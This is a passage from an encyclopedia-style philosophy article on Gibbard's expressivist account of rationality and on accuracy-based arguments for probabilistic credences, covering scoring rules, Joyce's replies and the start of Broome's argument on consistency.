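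People can also act on norms they do not accept. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many subjects obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Gibbard thinks they accepted norms against hurting people but were in the grip of norms of politeness and cooperation. A person's actions are therefore only partial evidence of the norms she accepts.

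Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, objects that people can accept a norm without being motivated to follow it. For example, he might conclude in a discussion of tax evasion that he is morally required to report his betting income, yet have no motivation to report it. Gibbard could reply that accepting a norm requires only a readiness to speak in favor of it. But Gibbard's opponents could agree with that, since anyone who believes something is disposed to say so in some circumstances.

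Gibbard has since qualified his view. His *Reply to Commentators* (2022) discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's case of a man who is convinced that he must phone his doctor for test results but is too frightened to do it. Gibbard suspects that the man is really thinking "I must call, but not quite yet". He had sometimes held that nobody can fully believe that they must do something right now and fail to do it. He now makes the weaker claim that such a person is inconsistent, though he is not sure he needs to weaken it. He also admits that standard psychology does not include a special state of accepting norms and that the reasonable bet may be that there isn't one, so the 1990 theory rests partly on an empirical guess.

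### Pairs of worlds and norms

Most judgments about rationality mix norms with facts. Someone might say of Ana, a nurse due at work this morning, "If she is ill, it is rational for her to rest." The speaker may not know whether Ana is ill, and so may have no view about whether she should rest today. It is not obvious which norm the speaker is expressing.

Gibbard's solution uses complete systems of norms, each of which classifies every option in every possible situation as required, optional or forbidden. An option is permitted if it is required or optional. Nobody's views are this complete, but we can represent a person's views by the set of complete systems that those views do not rule out. Gibbard then pairs each complete system of norms with each complete description of the facts. To make a judgment is to rule out some of these pairs, and the content of the judgment is the set of pairs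 that remain.

Suppose there are only two possibilities about the facts and three systems of norms to consider.

| Norms | Ana is ill | Ana is well |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | rest is optional | rest is optional |
| Moderate | rest is required | rest is forbidden |
| Stern | rest is forbidden | rest is forbidden |

Each of the six cells pairs a way the world might be with a set of norms. Someone who judges that it is rational for Ana to rest rules out the three cells in which rest is forbidden. Someone who judges that, if she is ill, it is rational for her to rest rules out only the cell where she is ill and the stern norms apply.

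Suppose the speaker takes Ana's temperature and learns that she is ill. This rules out the right-hand column and leaves only the lenient and moderate cells on the left, where rest is permitted. For Gibbard, the conclusion follows in the sense that anyone who accepts the conditional and accepts that Ana is ill has already ruled out every case in which it would be irrational for her to rest.

The conditional is a weak judgment, since it leaves open the cell where Ana is well and the stern norms apply. A speaker who thinks that illness always justifies rest accepts a stronger judgment, which rules out the whole stern row.

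The table also separates doubt about the facts from doubt about the norms. Suppose Ben accepts the moderate norms but does not know whether Ana is ill, while Carla knows that Ana is ill but is undecided between the lenient norms and the stern ones. Neither can say whether it is rational for Ana to rest. Taking Ana's temperature would settle the question for Ben, but Carla has to decide how much illness excuses.

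### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced the acceptance of norms with the more familiar idea of planning. He argues that when Ana asks what she ought to do, she is asking what to do, and she answers by forming a plan. People can also plan for situations they will never face. I can decide what to do if I am Julius Caesar at the Rubicon, with his evidence and his army, and in doing so I reach a view about what Caesar ought to have done.

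Gibbard treats beliefs in the same way. His example in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009) is the theory of natural selection, which we have good grounds to believe and David Hume, writing a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, did not. Roughly, someone who says this expresses a plan to believe the theory if she has our evidence, but not if she has Hume's. (Gibbard has a further account of why credences should aim at truth.)

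Gibbard keeps almost the same formal device but replaces complete systems of norms with complete contingency plans, which he calls hyperplans. The advantage is that nobody doubts that people make plans, or that plans can conflict. Gibbard credits Bratman's work on planning with prompting the change, though he did not follow Bratman exactly.

The word "plan" caused problems, however, because an ordinary plan picks out one thing to do, whereas a judgment about what is rational may leave several options open. If Ana has a day off and sees no reason to prefer a swim to a run or a run to a swim, she may plan to swim without thinking it would be irrational to run. We also don't plan our beliefs and feelings the way we plan a journey. In his 2022 reply, Gibbard therefore suggests avoiding the word and speaking of what a person permits, requires and forbids herself. To believe that an act is permissible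 in some situation is to permit it to oneself for the case of being in that situation. Ana permits herself both the swim and the run, and then picks one.

### Preferences and what is preferable

Gibbard explains many evaluative words through the attitudes they call for. An act is admirable if admiring it is warranted, and a claim is credible if believing it is warranted. In "Preference and Preferability" (1998), he considers how what people prefer relates to what is preferable. On the same pattern, one option is preferable to another if preferring it is warranted. Someone who says that Otto's twinge on Wednesday is preferable to his agony on Tuesday expresses norms that require preferring the twinge.

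A utility function summarizes a person's preferences, so anyone who accepts norms for preferring can judge the function by those norms. Norms that require people to mind pain equally on every day of the week rule out Otto's utility of 0 for agony on a Tuesday and allow Ruth's −100. They may allow many other functions too. If a passion for stamps is optional under these norms, the collector's utilities and her friends' are all acceptable.

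Gibbard describes himself as a Bayesian about the aims and credences people ought to have, rather than the ones they do have. A Bayesian represents belief by credences that obey the probability axioms, and revises them as evidence comes in. Gibbard speaks of the utility function that a person ideally ought to have. On this approach, the formal theory from the previous sections can describe both what someone wants and what, on the norms we accept, she ought to want.

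Gibbard's own test case in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* is harder than Otto's. He imagines a woman who would rather starve to death than weigh enough to stay alive. Anorexia is an illness, and many people who have it are torn about what they want, but Gibbard stipulates that this woman is ideally coherent. Her preferences do not conflict, and no one can talk her out of them by pointing to another of her aims. If we give starving a utility of 1 and surviving a utility of 0, she maximizes expected utility by refusing food.

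A moderate Humean has no complaint about the preferences of a woman who starves herself for the sake of a figure. Most other people think it makes no sense for her to starve herself, and Gibbard can explain what they are thinking without supposing that there is a fact about the value of her life. On his account, they accept norms that forbid starving oneself for that reason, and these norms apply to anyone in exactly her circumstances, even someone who shares her preferences and rejects the norms. She understands the word "rational" but accepts norms on which starving is the thing to do, so she and her critics really disagree.

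On Gibbard's analysis, a Humean who says that the woman is not irrational is also expressing norms, ones that permit any consistent preference. Even if Hume is right that a desire cannot be false, that does not settle whether to permit it. The moderate Humean view is therefore one answer among others to the question of what to care about, and it needs a defence like the rest.

Critics of a preference also need a way to tell a mistake from a difference in taste, and Gibbard offers a test in his *Reply*. He can't stand asparagus, and his wife loves it. He asks how to feel about eating asparagus if he is his wife, with her tastes, and his answer is to love it. He then considers being someone who delights in torturing people. Even for that case, he opposes taking delight in it and demands a change. He thinks this is what it means to regard cruelty as more than a matter of taste.

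We can apply the same test to Otto. Suppose you are about to become Otto, with his indifference, and you ask whether to schedule the agony for Tuesday. If you would still rule it out, you think Otto is making a mistake. If you would accept it, you agree with Street. People who find the asparagus case easy may find this one hard, which helps explain why philosophers still disagree about it.

### Norms inside longer sentences

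The best-known objection to expressivism comes from the philosophers Peter Geach and John Searle, who raised it in the early 1960s. It is often called the Frege–Geach problem, because Geach took the underlying point from the logician Gottlob Frege. Sinnott-Armstrong illustrates it with an argument along these lines:

1. Killing is wrong.
2. If killing is wrong, then hiring a killer is wrong.
3. So hiring a killer is wrong.

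The argument is obviously valid. But suppose the meaning of "wrong" lies in its use to express disapproval. Someone who asserts line 1 expresses disapproval of killing. Someone who asserts line 2 does not, since a person who saw nothing wrong with killing could accept it. The word then seems to have different meanings in the two lines, which would make the argument invalid by equivocation.

Expressivists since R. M. Hare have replied that they never meant to explain each sentence separately. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, yet "green" means the same in both, because the meaning of the longer sentence depends in a regular way on the meanings of its parts. Expressivists need a rule for working out which state of mind a complex sentence expresses, and Gibbard's pairs provide one. "Killing is wrong" picks out the same set of pairs wherever it occurs,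 and we apply the rule for "if" to that set, as we did in Ana's case.

Sinnott-Armstrong grants that this accounts for the validity of the argument, but he doubts that the account is distinctively expressivist. We could analyse claims about causes in the same way, by pairing possible laws of nature with possible states of the world, and still think that causes exist independently of us. Someone who believes in objective facts about rationality could likewise use Gibbard's table unchanged. This seems right, so the table alone is no evidence for expressivism. It removes an objection, but the case for expressivism has to come from what Gibbard says about the states of mind involved.

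Sinnott-Armstrong also asks what is wrong with accepting the premises and denying the conclusion. Someone who believes in normative facts can answer that anyone who does this must have said something false. In 1990 Gibbard denied that judgments of rationality were true or false, so he gave the practical answer that people need the benefits of discussing norms together, and nobody will take an inconsistent speaker seriously. But Sinnott-Armstrong points out that he does not stop talking to his boss or his friends when their views are inconsistent, and that often nobody notices the inconsistency.

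Plans allow a better answer. Suppose Ana can only rest or go to work, and has ruled out both. She has then ruled out every pair that fits the facts, so nothing she can do accords with her views. She has this problem even if she never discusses it with anyone. An inconsistency about somebody else's situation is less pressing, but it has the same structure, because she cannot complete her plans without changing her mind.

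### Being undecided and being indifferent

The word "not" is harder for expressivists to explain than "if". In 1999 Nicholas Unwin pointed out that "not" can go in three different places in a report of what someone thinks, and Schroeder (2008) develops the point at length in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*. The following example uses Ben's view of Ana's resting and assumes that to think an act irrational is to reject it.

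| What Ben thinks | Ben's attitude |
|---|---|
| Ben thinks that resting is irrational | Ben rejects resting |
| Ben does not think that resting is irrational | Ben does not reject resting |
| Ben thinks that resting is not irrational | ? |
| Ben thinks that not resting is irrational | Ben rejects not resting |

The left has three places for "not" and the right has only two, so the right leaves out an important attitude, that of thinking that resting is all right. If Ben has never thought about the matter, he does not reject resting, but he does not think it is all right either. And if he does think it is all right, he need not think that Ana has to rest.

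According to Schroeder, Gibbard ran into this problem in *Thinking How to Live*. Gibbard defined the content of a judgment in terms of imaginary people who have made up their minds about everything. As Schroeder reads him, such a person has always decided either to do a thing or not to do it. Anyone who thinks that resting is not irrational must then think that not resting is irrational, so the last two rows of the table no longer differ.

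In 2006, James Dreier proposed a repair that distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. If Ben is undecided about whether Ana should rest, he still has to settle the question, whereas if he is indifferent, he has concluded that it doesn't matter whether she rests. Someone who has made up her mind about everything can be indifferent but not undecided.

The pairs from 1990 can already represent the difference between indecision and indifference, because they include the class of optional acts. While Ben is undecided, he leaves open some systems of norms that forbid resting and some that require it. Once he is indifferent, he leaves open only systems that make resting optional. He has then ruled out more systems, though he is no closer to telling Ana to rest.

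Norms can also permit either of two options without treating them as equally good. In the previous section, someone had no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, and still had none when a dealer added a dollar to the egg. A system of norms could permit her to choose either the egg or the album, whether or not the dollar is added, but forbid her to take the egg alone when she could have the egg and the dollar. Such norms permit a gap in her preferences, which is different from being indifferent or undecided.

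Schroeder thinks Dreier's repair is the best of those he considers but leaves the main problem unsolved. Expressivists can call the missing attitude tolerance and say that Ben tolerates resting, but they then have to explain why rejecting a thing is inconsistent with tolerating it. In familiar cases of inconsistency, a person takes one attitude to two things that cannot both hold, as when she believes that the shop is open and that it is closed, or intends both to go and to stay. Rejecting and tolerating, by contrast, are different attitudes to the same thing. Gibbard's device guarantees that they clash by assigning them sets of pairs that do not overlap, but in Schroeder's view this assumes what he needed to explain. Longer sentences add to the problem, since "Resting is irrational and so is working" would seem to need an attitude of its own, its negation another, and so on without end.

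Schroeder's own solution is to split the attitude into two parts. Ordinary beliefs cause no difficulty because believing that grass is green already has two parts, a general attitude (belief) and a content (that grass is green), and a "not" can go between them. He suggests that disapproving of murder is likewise being in favour of blaming people for murder. Someone who thinks that murder is not wrong is then in favour of not blaming people for it. This fills the gap in the table, and the two views are now inconsistent in the familiar way, since nobody can both blame people for murder and not blame them for it.

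Other philosophers think Schroeder asks for too much. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder explain "not" by a basic clash between assenting to something and dissenting from it. They argue that a theory with only one basic attitude also has to assume an inconsistency somewhere. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* proposes that expressivists add structure with a quantifier, a word like "all" or "some", instead of a further activity such as blaming.

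Gibbard's more recent account suggests another answer. He identifies forbidding and permitting by the roles they play as a person moves towards action. To forbid yourself an option is to take it off the list from which you will pick, and to permit it is to settle on leaving it there. You cannot do both because they are opposite answers to the same question. This seems to explain simple judgments about one's own choices well, but it is less clear that it extends to long sentences mixing norms and facts, where Schroeder's demand for an explanation is strongest.

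### Which norms?

Even if Gibbard has answered all these objections, he has explained only what Street and the defenders of Parfit are doing when they argue about indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and not who is right. Critics may feel that he has changed the subject, because they wanted to know whether the coherent anorexic ought to eat and he has told them what it is to think that she ought to.

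Gibbard accepts that these are separate questions and thinks they have to be. If the meaning of "rational" settled how to live, everyone with the wrong view about how to live would be misusing a word. In his *Reply* he gives the example of egoists, who count only their own interests, and universalists, who count everyone's. Both views pass every formal test, so we have to decide between them by thinking about what to do when our interests conflict with other people's. Gibbard leans towards utilitarianism and argued for it in his Tanner Lectures.

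This does not make every answer as good as any other, because people also accept norms about which norms to accept. Someone may accept a rule against drinking alcohol but think others are free to reject it. Gibbard calls this an existential commitment. Someone who thinks drinking is irrational also accepts higher-order norms that require everyone to accept the rule. When we call the anorexic irrational, we are claiming that she ought to replace her norms with ours, not just reporting which norms we accept.

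Sinnott-Armstrong sees a regress here. A man might accept a norm against volunteering for any war, and a second norm that requires everyone to accept the first. If he regards the second norm as a personal commitment, he does not think that volunteering is irrational. We could add a third norm requiring everyone to accept the second, but the same problem would arise for the third, and so on. Gibbard's asparagus test may stop the regress, because it requires the man to consider only one more situation, however many levels of norms there are. He asks what to do if he is someone who rejects all of these norms. If he still rules out volunteering, he regards it as irrational. Otherwise, he is describing a personal commitment.

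It is harder to say why we should trust our norms over hers. Gibbard answers that everyone has to start by trusting their own judgment to some degree. Someone who gave their own judgment no weight could not use it to conclude anything, including that it was untrustworthy. In his *Reply* he says that inquiry needs "some cautious, defeasible faith in our powers of judgment". He compares a person thinking through a hard question to a good philosophy teacher, who draws out the students' ideas, points out where they conflict, and asks the students to respond. Gibbard doubts that anyone can give more precise instructions, and he thinks decision theory cannot help much, because we would already need the answers in order to apply it.

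In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard argues that trusting oneself leads to some trust in others. We often defer to people because they share our norms and know more than we do, as when we ask a doctor how to get well. But other people also influence what we think is worth wanting. Each of us picked up most of our norms from parents, friends and teachers, without checking them first. If I thought other people's views about what is worth wanting deserved no weight, I would have to think that my own norms came from a worthless source. So if I trust my norms, I should give some weight to what others think, and it would be strange to do this only for people who influenced me in the past.

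This argument has some force against the coherent anorexic. Her norms may also have come from other people, and if she trusts them, she has a reason to listen to the people who now tell her to eat. But its force is limited, because she can accept higher-order norms that require her to discount anyone who disagrees with her about food. Her critics will reply that those norms are as bad as her others. They cannot prove this to her from premises she accepts, and Gibbard does not claim that they can. But they do not have to give up their own view just because hers is coherent.

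People can also go wrong through no fault of their own when they trust others. Suppose Ana asks an experienced colleague whether to rest, follows the advice, and the advice is bad. We may want to say that it made sense for her to think as she did, but that she was wrong. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, argues that Gibbard has trouble allowing for some mistakes of this sort, while Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, defends a refined version of Gibbard's account. Gibbard can draw the basic distinction, since a person can have one plan for what to do in Ana's situation and another for whom to believe in it. It is harder to say what would make the advice bad, if not some fact about what Ana ought to do.

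Gibbard has moved closer to his opponents on this point. In *Thinking How to Live* he argued that normative words pick out a natural property, even though the concept we use to think about it is not naturalistic. For example, if the thing to do were always whatever produced the most happiness, then being the thing to do would just be the property of producing the most happiness. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, deny that this closes the gap between expressivism and realism. Gibbard is now willing to call normative claims true, in the sense that someone who had settled every question about how to live would either agree or disagree with them. He prefers not to call them facts, because he thinks people often use that word to bludgeon those who disagree.

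## Gibbard on why credences should aim at truth

If Ruth expresses norms when she calls Otto's credence in a rain of frogs irrational, we can still ask why anyone should accept norms for credences, including the Bayesian norm that they obey the probability axioms. The Dutch book argument offers one reason, but losing money doesn't seem to be what makes a belief faulty. Someone paid by a millionaire to believe that the earth is flat would be richer, but her belief would be no better. Some philosophers have therefore tried to show that inconsistent credences are further from the truth than they need to be.

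### Measuring distance from the truth

Joyce (1998) gave an influential argument of this kind in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A credence can be closer to the truth or further from it, whereas a full belief is either right or wrong. If it rains, a credence of 0.8 in rain is more accurate than a credence of 0.6, though neither is exactly right.

A scoring rule turns this idea into numbers. It assigns a penalty to each credence, depending on whether the proposition is true. The best-known rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, counts a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0 and squares the gap between that number and the credence. We can add up the penalties for several propositions. (Brier took the average, which makes no difference to the comparisons below.)

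| Credences in rain and in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

One set of credences dominates another when its penalty is lower in every possible case. The credences in the first row add up to more than 1, and those in the second row dominate them because their penalty is lower whatever the weather. The credences in the third row, Joyce's own example, add up to less than 1, and those in the fourth row dominate them.

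A graph shows why this happens, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the total penalty is the square of the distance to the truth. Probabilistic credences lie on the straight line between those two points. From anywhere off the line, moving to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends. Once on the line, you cannot get closer to one end without getting further from the other.

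De Finetti had proved that, for any credences that break the probability axioms, some probabilistic credences dominate them under the squared-error rule. He and Savage used this result in an imaginary game. A miser receives a dollar, reports a number for each of several propositions, and pays back a penalty once the truth is known. With Brier's averaging, a miser who reports 0.6 and 0.2 loses a penny he could have kept, whatever the truth is. Joyce dropped the game and treated the penalty as a measure of how bad the beliefs are as beliefs. Anyone can use the score to evaluate credences, but Joyce does not suppose that people choose their credences in order to score well.

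Richard Pettigrew later developed the argument at length. As *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* presents it, the argument starts from the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of a credence's value as a credence. It then concludes that inconsistent credences are dominated however we measure accuracy, but this result depends on which measures we allow.

### Does a love of truth favor one measure?

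Suppose we penalize the gap itself instead of its square. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 then have a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whatever the weather, and so do credences of 0.5 and 0.5, so inconsistency doesn't increase the penalty. It can even lower it. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce considers a fair die. Someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face has a penalty of 5/6 for the face that comes up and 1/6 for each of the other five, or about 1.67 in total. Someone with a credence of 0 in each face has a penalty of only 1, even though one face must come up.

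Joyce thinks this disqualifies the linear rule. Gibbard, in "Rational Credence and the Value of Truth" (2008), asks whether a pure concern for truth gives anyone a reason to reject it. Someone who cares only about the truth wants to be more confident of a proposition if it is true and less confident if it is false. The linear rule reflects that preference as well as the squared-error rule does. The two rules differ in how much value they assign to each further step towards the truth, and caring only about the truth does not seem to determine which assignment is right.

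The choice matters even to someone whose credences are consistent. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 in rain and wonders whether some other credence, x, would be more accurate. On the linear rule, she expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − x) + 0.3 × x = 0.7 − 0.4x.

This is 0.42 if she stays at 0.7 and 0.30 if she moves to 1. If she cares about truth in the way the linear rule describes, she should want to be certain of rain, although she has learned nothing new about the weather. On the squared-error rule, she expects a penalty of

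0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when x is 0.7. She expects to do best with the credence she has. A rule under which this holds for every probabilistic credence is a proper scoring rule.

If we raise the gap to a different power, she would want to believe something different. The figures below follow from a formula in Joyce's paper.

| Penalty | Credence she expects to do best, starting from 0.7 |
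|---|---|
| The gap itself | 1 |
| The gap to the power 1.5 | about 0.84 |
| The gap squared | 0.70 |
| The gap cubed | about 0.60 |

Powers below 2 push her towards certainty and powers above 2 push her towards the middle. Only the square leaves her where she is.

Many other rules are also proper, and they need not treat truths and falsehoods alike. Gibbard emphasizes, as Joyce reports, that you can choose almost any smooth penalty that falls as your credence in a truth rises, then calculate a penalty for falsehoods that makes the pair proper. For example, if the penalty for a credence of x in a truth is 1 − x, the matching penalty for a credence of x in a falsehood is −x − ln(1 − x), which is about 0.50 for a credence of 0.7 and 1.40 for a credence of 0.9. Someone who cared about truth in this uneven way would be content with her credences. But her dislike of confident error has to match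 her liking for confident truth exactly, and it is hard to see why a love of truth would make the two match.

### Credences as guides

Gibbard's alternative begins with the fact that people act on their credences. He calls a credence's usefulness for this purpose its guidance value.

Imagine a machine that sells tickets worth 1 if some proposition S is true and nothing if it is false. The machine sets the price at random, and every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely. You buy a ticket whenever your credence in S, x, is higher than the price. You therefore buy in a fraction x of cases, and since the prices you accept are spread evenly between 0 and x, you pay x/2 on average when you buy. Counting the occasions when you don't buy, your average gain is

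- x × (1 − x/2) = x − x²/2 if S is true, and
- x × (0 − x/2) = −x²/2 if S is false.

We can rewrite the first gain as ½ − ½(1 − x)². In both cases, the gain is a fixed amount (½ if S is true, 0 if it is false) minus half the squared error. The fixed amount doesn't depend on your credence, so ranking credences by how well they guide these purchases is the same as ranking them by squared error. We get this result without assuming at the start that errors should be squared.

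Suppose your probability for S is p. The expected gain from letting a credence of x guide your purchases is then px − x²/2. If p is 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Credence that guides the purchases | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | 0.245 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.200 |

With a credence of 0.9, you would also buy tickets at prices between 0.7 and 0.9. You estimate that those tickets are worth 0.7, so you would overpay by 0.1 on average. This would happen in a fifth of all cases, so your average loss over all cases would be 0.02. With a credence of 0.5, you would lose the same amount by turning down tickets that you consider underpriced. The woman who wanted to become certain of rain has a good reason not to become certain, because she would then pay almost any price for a ticket.

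The same machine shows what is wrong with inconsistent credences. Suppose it sells tickets on rain and, separately, tickets on no rain. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in each gains 0.42 on average from one kind of ticket and loses 0.18 on the other, which leaves her with 0.24 whatever the weather. With a credence of 0.5 in each, she would have gained 0.25. Unlike the victim of a Dutch book, she makes money, and nobody has chosen the bets to exploit her, but she still does worse than she could have.

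Guidance value also explains why you would want to find out more. If you learn whether S is true before you use the machine, you will gain ½ if it is true and nothing if it is false. With a credence of 0.7 in S, you expect to gain 0.35 this way, 0.105 more than if you remain uncertain.

Many decisions have the same structure as buying a ticket at a random price. You take an umbrella if your credence in rain is high enough, and how high it has to be depends on how much you mind carrying the umbrella and getting wet. If you don't know what decisions you will face, you don't know what thresholds your credence will have to meet. The random price represents that uncertainty.

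We have no reason to think every threshold is equally likely, so guidance value does not always lead to squared error. The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that proper scoring rules correspond to different ways of weighting the thresholds. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses this theorem to argue that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face.

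For someone who mostly decides whether to insure against rare disasters, it matters a great deal whether the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Under the squared-error rule, a person whose credence is 0.001 expects a credence of 0.01 to be worse by only 0.000081. A person whose credence is 0.5 expects a credence of 0.509 to be worse by the same amount. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, would suit the person deciding about insurance better. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence you gave to what actually happened. It gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and makes the mistake about the flood about forty times as serious as the mistake near the middle.

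If someone will face only one decision, guidance value constrains her credences much less. A person who takes an umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 0.5 will take it at either 0.7 or 0.9, so the two credences guide her equally well. She has a reason to care about the difference only if she might face decisions with thresholds between them.

Gibbard's account explains why a rational person's credences look as if she wanted the truth for its own sake, without assuming that she does. She needs some aims, since the tickets have to pay out in something she wants, but any aims will do. Even the coherent Caligula would be more successful at making people suffer if his credences guided him well. The account also assumes that people should buy whatever has a positive expected payoff, so it can't help persuade someone who doubts expected utility theory. Gibbard also gives up Joyce's hope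 of defending the probability axioms without appealing to practical success.

### Joyce's reply

Gibbard's essay appeared with two replies, by Frank Arntzenius and Eric Swanson, in Gendler and Hawthorne's *Oxford Studies in Epistemology, Volume 2*. Gibbard answered both in "Aiming at Truth Over Time".

The passage of time complicates his challenge. Suppose the woman with a credence of 0.7 in rain cares about her accuracy tomorrow as well as today, and she expects to see a new forecast tonight. If she becomes certain now, the forecast cannot change her mind, because a Bayesian who starts with a credence of 1 in something stays at 1 whatever she learns. So she has a reason to wait, even on the linear rule. But caring about future accuracy may only postpone the problem, because once she has seen the last forecast she will ever get, the linear rule again favors becoming certain.

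Joyce responds to Gibbard in *Accuracy and Coherence*, conceding that two of his own assumptions from 1998 were too strong. One was that the penalty for a credence should depend only on its distance from the truth, so that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is as good as a credence of 0.2 in a falsehood. The other was a symmetry condition on mixtures of equally accurate credences. He then offers two ways to do without these assumptions.

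The first adapts Gibbard's own reasoning. Someone who expects other credences to be more accurate than hers is like a person who says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Her own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on them. Joyce infers that a good scoring rule should never put people in this position when their credences are clearly the right ones to have. Any probabilistic credences could be the right ones, because someone might know the objective chance of each possibility and nothing else relevant, and she should then match her credences to the chances. If so, the rule has to be proper.

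Joyce reaches this conclusion without mentioning bets, but he relies on a premise about which credences are rational given certain evidence, and that premise does not come from a desire for truth. Gibbard could reply that this confirms his point, since Joyce had to add something to the desire for truth to rule out the linear score. Joyce could answer that he was looking for a measure of accuracy, not a description of everything a lover of truth might want, and that we may test a measure against clear cases. A fair die is one such case. The linear score rates a credence of zero in every face as more accurate than a credence of 1/6 in each, which should make us suspicious of it.

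Patrick Maher has defended the linear rule as the natural one, partly because teachers average students' marks. Joyce replies that what seems natural varies with the task. On a circular archery target, an arrow 6 inches low and 6 inches to the right beats one 9 inches low and 2 inches to the right, because it is closer to the center. Adding the two errors would instead favor the second arrow, whose total is 11 inches rather than 12. Archers measure straight-line distance, as the squared-error rule does, because no direction of error matters more than another.

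Joyce's second route does not require a proper rule. He proves that inconsistent credences are always dominated by probabilistic ones if the scoring rule meets three conditions. Moving every credence closer to the truth has to lower the penalty. The penalty must be finite and vary continuously. And no probabilistic credences may do as badly as, or worse than, some inconsistent set in every possible case. (The proof covers credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.)

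Most of the dispute is about the last condition. It presupposes only that consistent credences are never ruled out in advance, not that inconsistent ones are irrational, and Joyce says that even people who doubt the probability axioms should accept that much. But the condition excludes some rules that otherwise look reasonable. On a single yes-or-no question, the cubed-error rule gives the result Joyce wants, because credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a penalty of 0.28, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25. In a race between three evenly matched horses, however, someone with a credence of 1/3 in each has a penalty of about 0.37 whichever horse wins. Someone with a credence of 0.41 in each has a penalty of about 0.34, although her credences add up to 1.23. Unless we already think that consistent credences should never be ruled out in advance, it isn't obvious that a lover of truth has to reject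 this rule.

Aaron Bronfman raised another problem for the argument from accuracy. Under every acceptable rule, some consistent credences may score better than a given inconsistent set, but they may be different credences under different rules. Joyce compares this to two theories of well-being that both imply a Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia. One ranks Sydney above Boston and Boston above Coober Pedy, and the other reverses the order, so she cannot conclude that moving to either place would be an improvement.

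Joyce answers that the objection fails if each context has one correct rule. We could use guidance value to choose such a rule if we knew how likely a person was to face each kind of decision, but we rarely know this even about ourselves. Joyce favors the squared-error rule when only accuracy matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sets out several competing arguments about which rules are legitimate, including Joyce's from 1998 and a later one by Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew.

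Joyce favors squared error partly because it reflects both how well calibrated a forecaster is and how well she sorts cases. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ben forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Carla forecasts 80% on five days, three of which turn out wet, and 10% on the other five, which all stay dry. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on exactly 30% of the days, but he never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Carla is slightly miscalibrated but sorts the days much better. Her average squared error is 0.145, and Ben's is 0.21. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this score is always the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for poor sorting. For Carla these are 0.025 and 0.12, and for Ben they are 0 and 0.21.

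### Otto again

If we accept a proper rule, whether for Gibbard's reasons or for Joyce's, anyone with probabilistic credences will expect her own to do best. Suppose Ruth's credence that it will rain frogs tomorrow is 0.001 and Otto's is 0.99. If each works out how well both credences would guide purchases from the ticket machine, each will expect their own to do better, so the result reassures Otto as much as Ruth.

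| Credence that guides the purchases | Expected gain as Otto sees it | Expected gain as Ruth sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.490 | −0.489 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | just above 0 |

Otto thinks Ruth would miss many bargains, and she thinks he would waste his money. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. When tomorrow passes without frogs, Otto will have lost 0.49 on average and Ruth almost nothing, but his prior will lead him to make the same calculation for the day after.

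We also cannot say that Otto was irrational just because he turned out to be wrong. If a fair coin lands heads, a gambler who was certain of heads on a hunch gets a perfect score, while someone who followed the evidence and gave heads a credence of 0.5 gets a squared-error penalty of 0.25.

Gibbard would have Ruth ask what to believe about frogs if she were in Otto's position, with his evidence. She can answer that she should give them almost no credence. But she cannot defend that answer to Otto by appealing to guidance value, because calculating it requires credences, and she and Otto disagree about which to use.

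## Broome on why consistency needs judgments about what matters

Otto's case suggests that consistency is a weak requirement, since he satisfies it. John Broome argues that it is not even a definite one until we have judged which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. Without that judgment, we cannot call even the dean's recruit inconsistent, whose preferences among three contracts run in a circle. A Humean who refuses to make such judgments has no usable rule of consistency left, and must accept that people can rationally have any pattern of preferences in the choices they actually face.

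Broome gave the argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which applies utility theory to what is good rather than to what people prefer, and developed it in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). The 1993 paper begins with two kinds of constraint that moderate Humeans accept. The first concerns means and ends. If you prefer the result of one act to the result of another, and have no preference between the acts themselves, you should prefer the first act. The second is consistency, and here Broome concentrates on transitivity, which few people doubt.

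### Maurice's holidays

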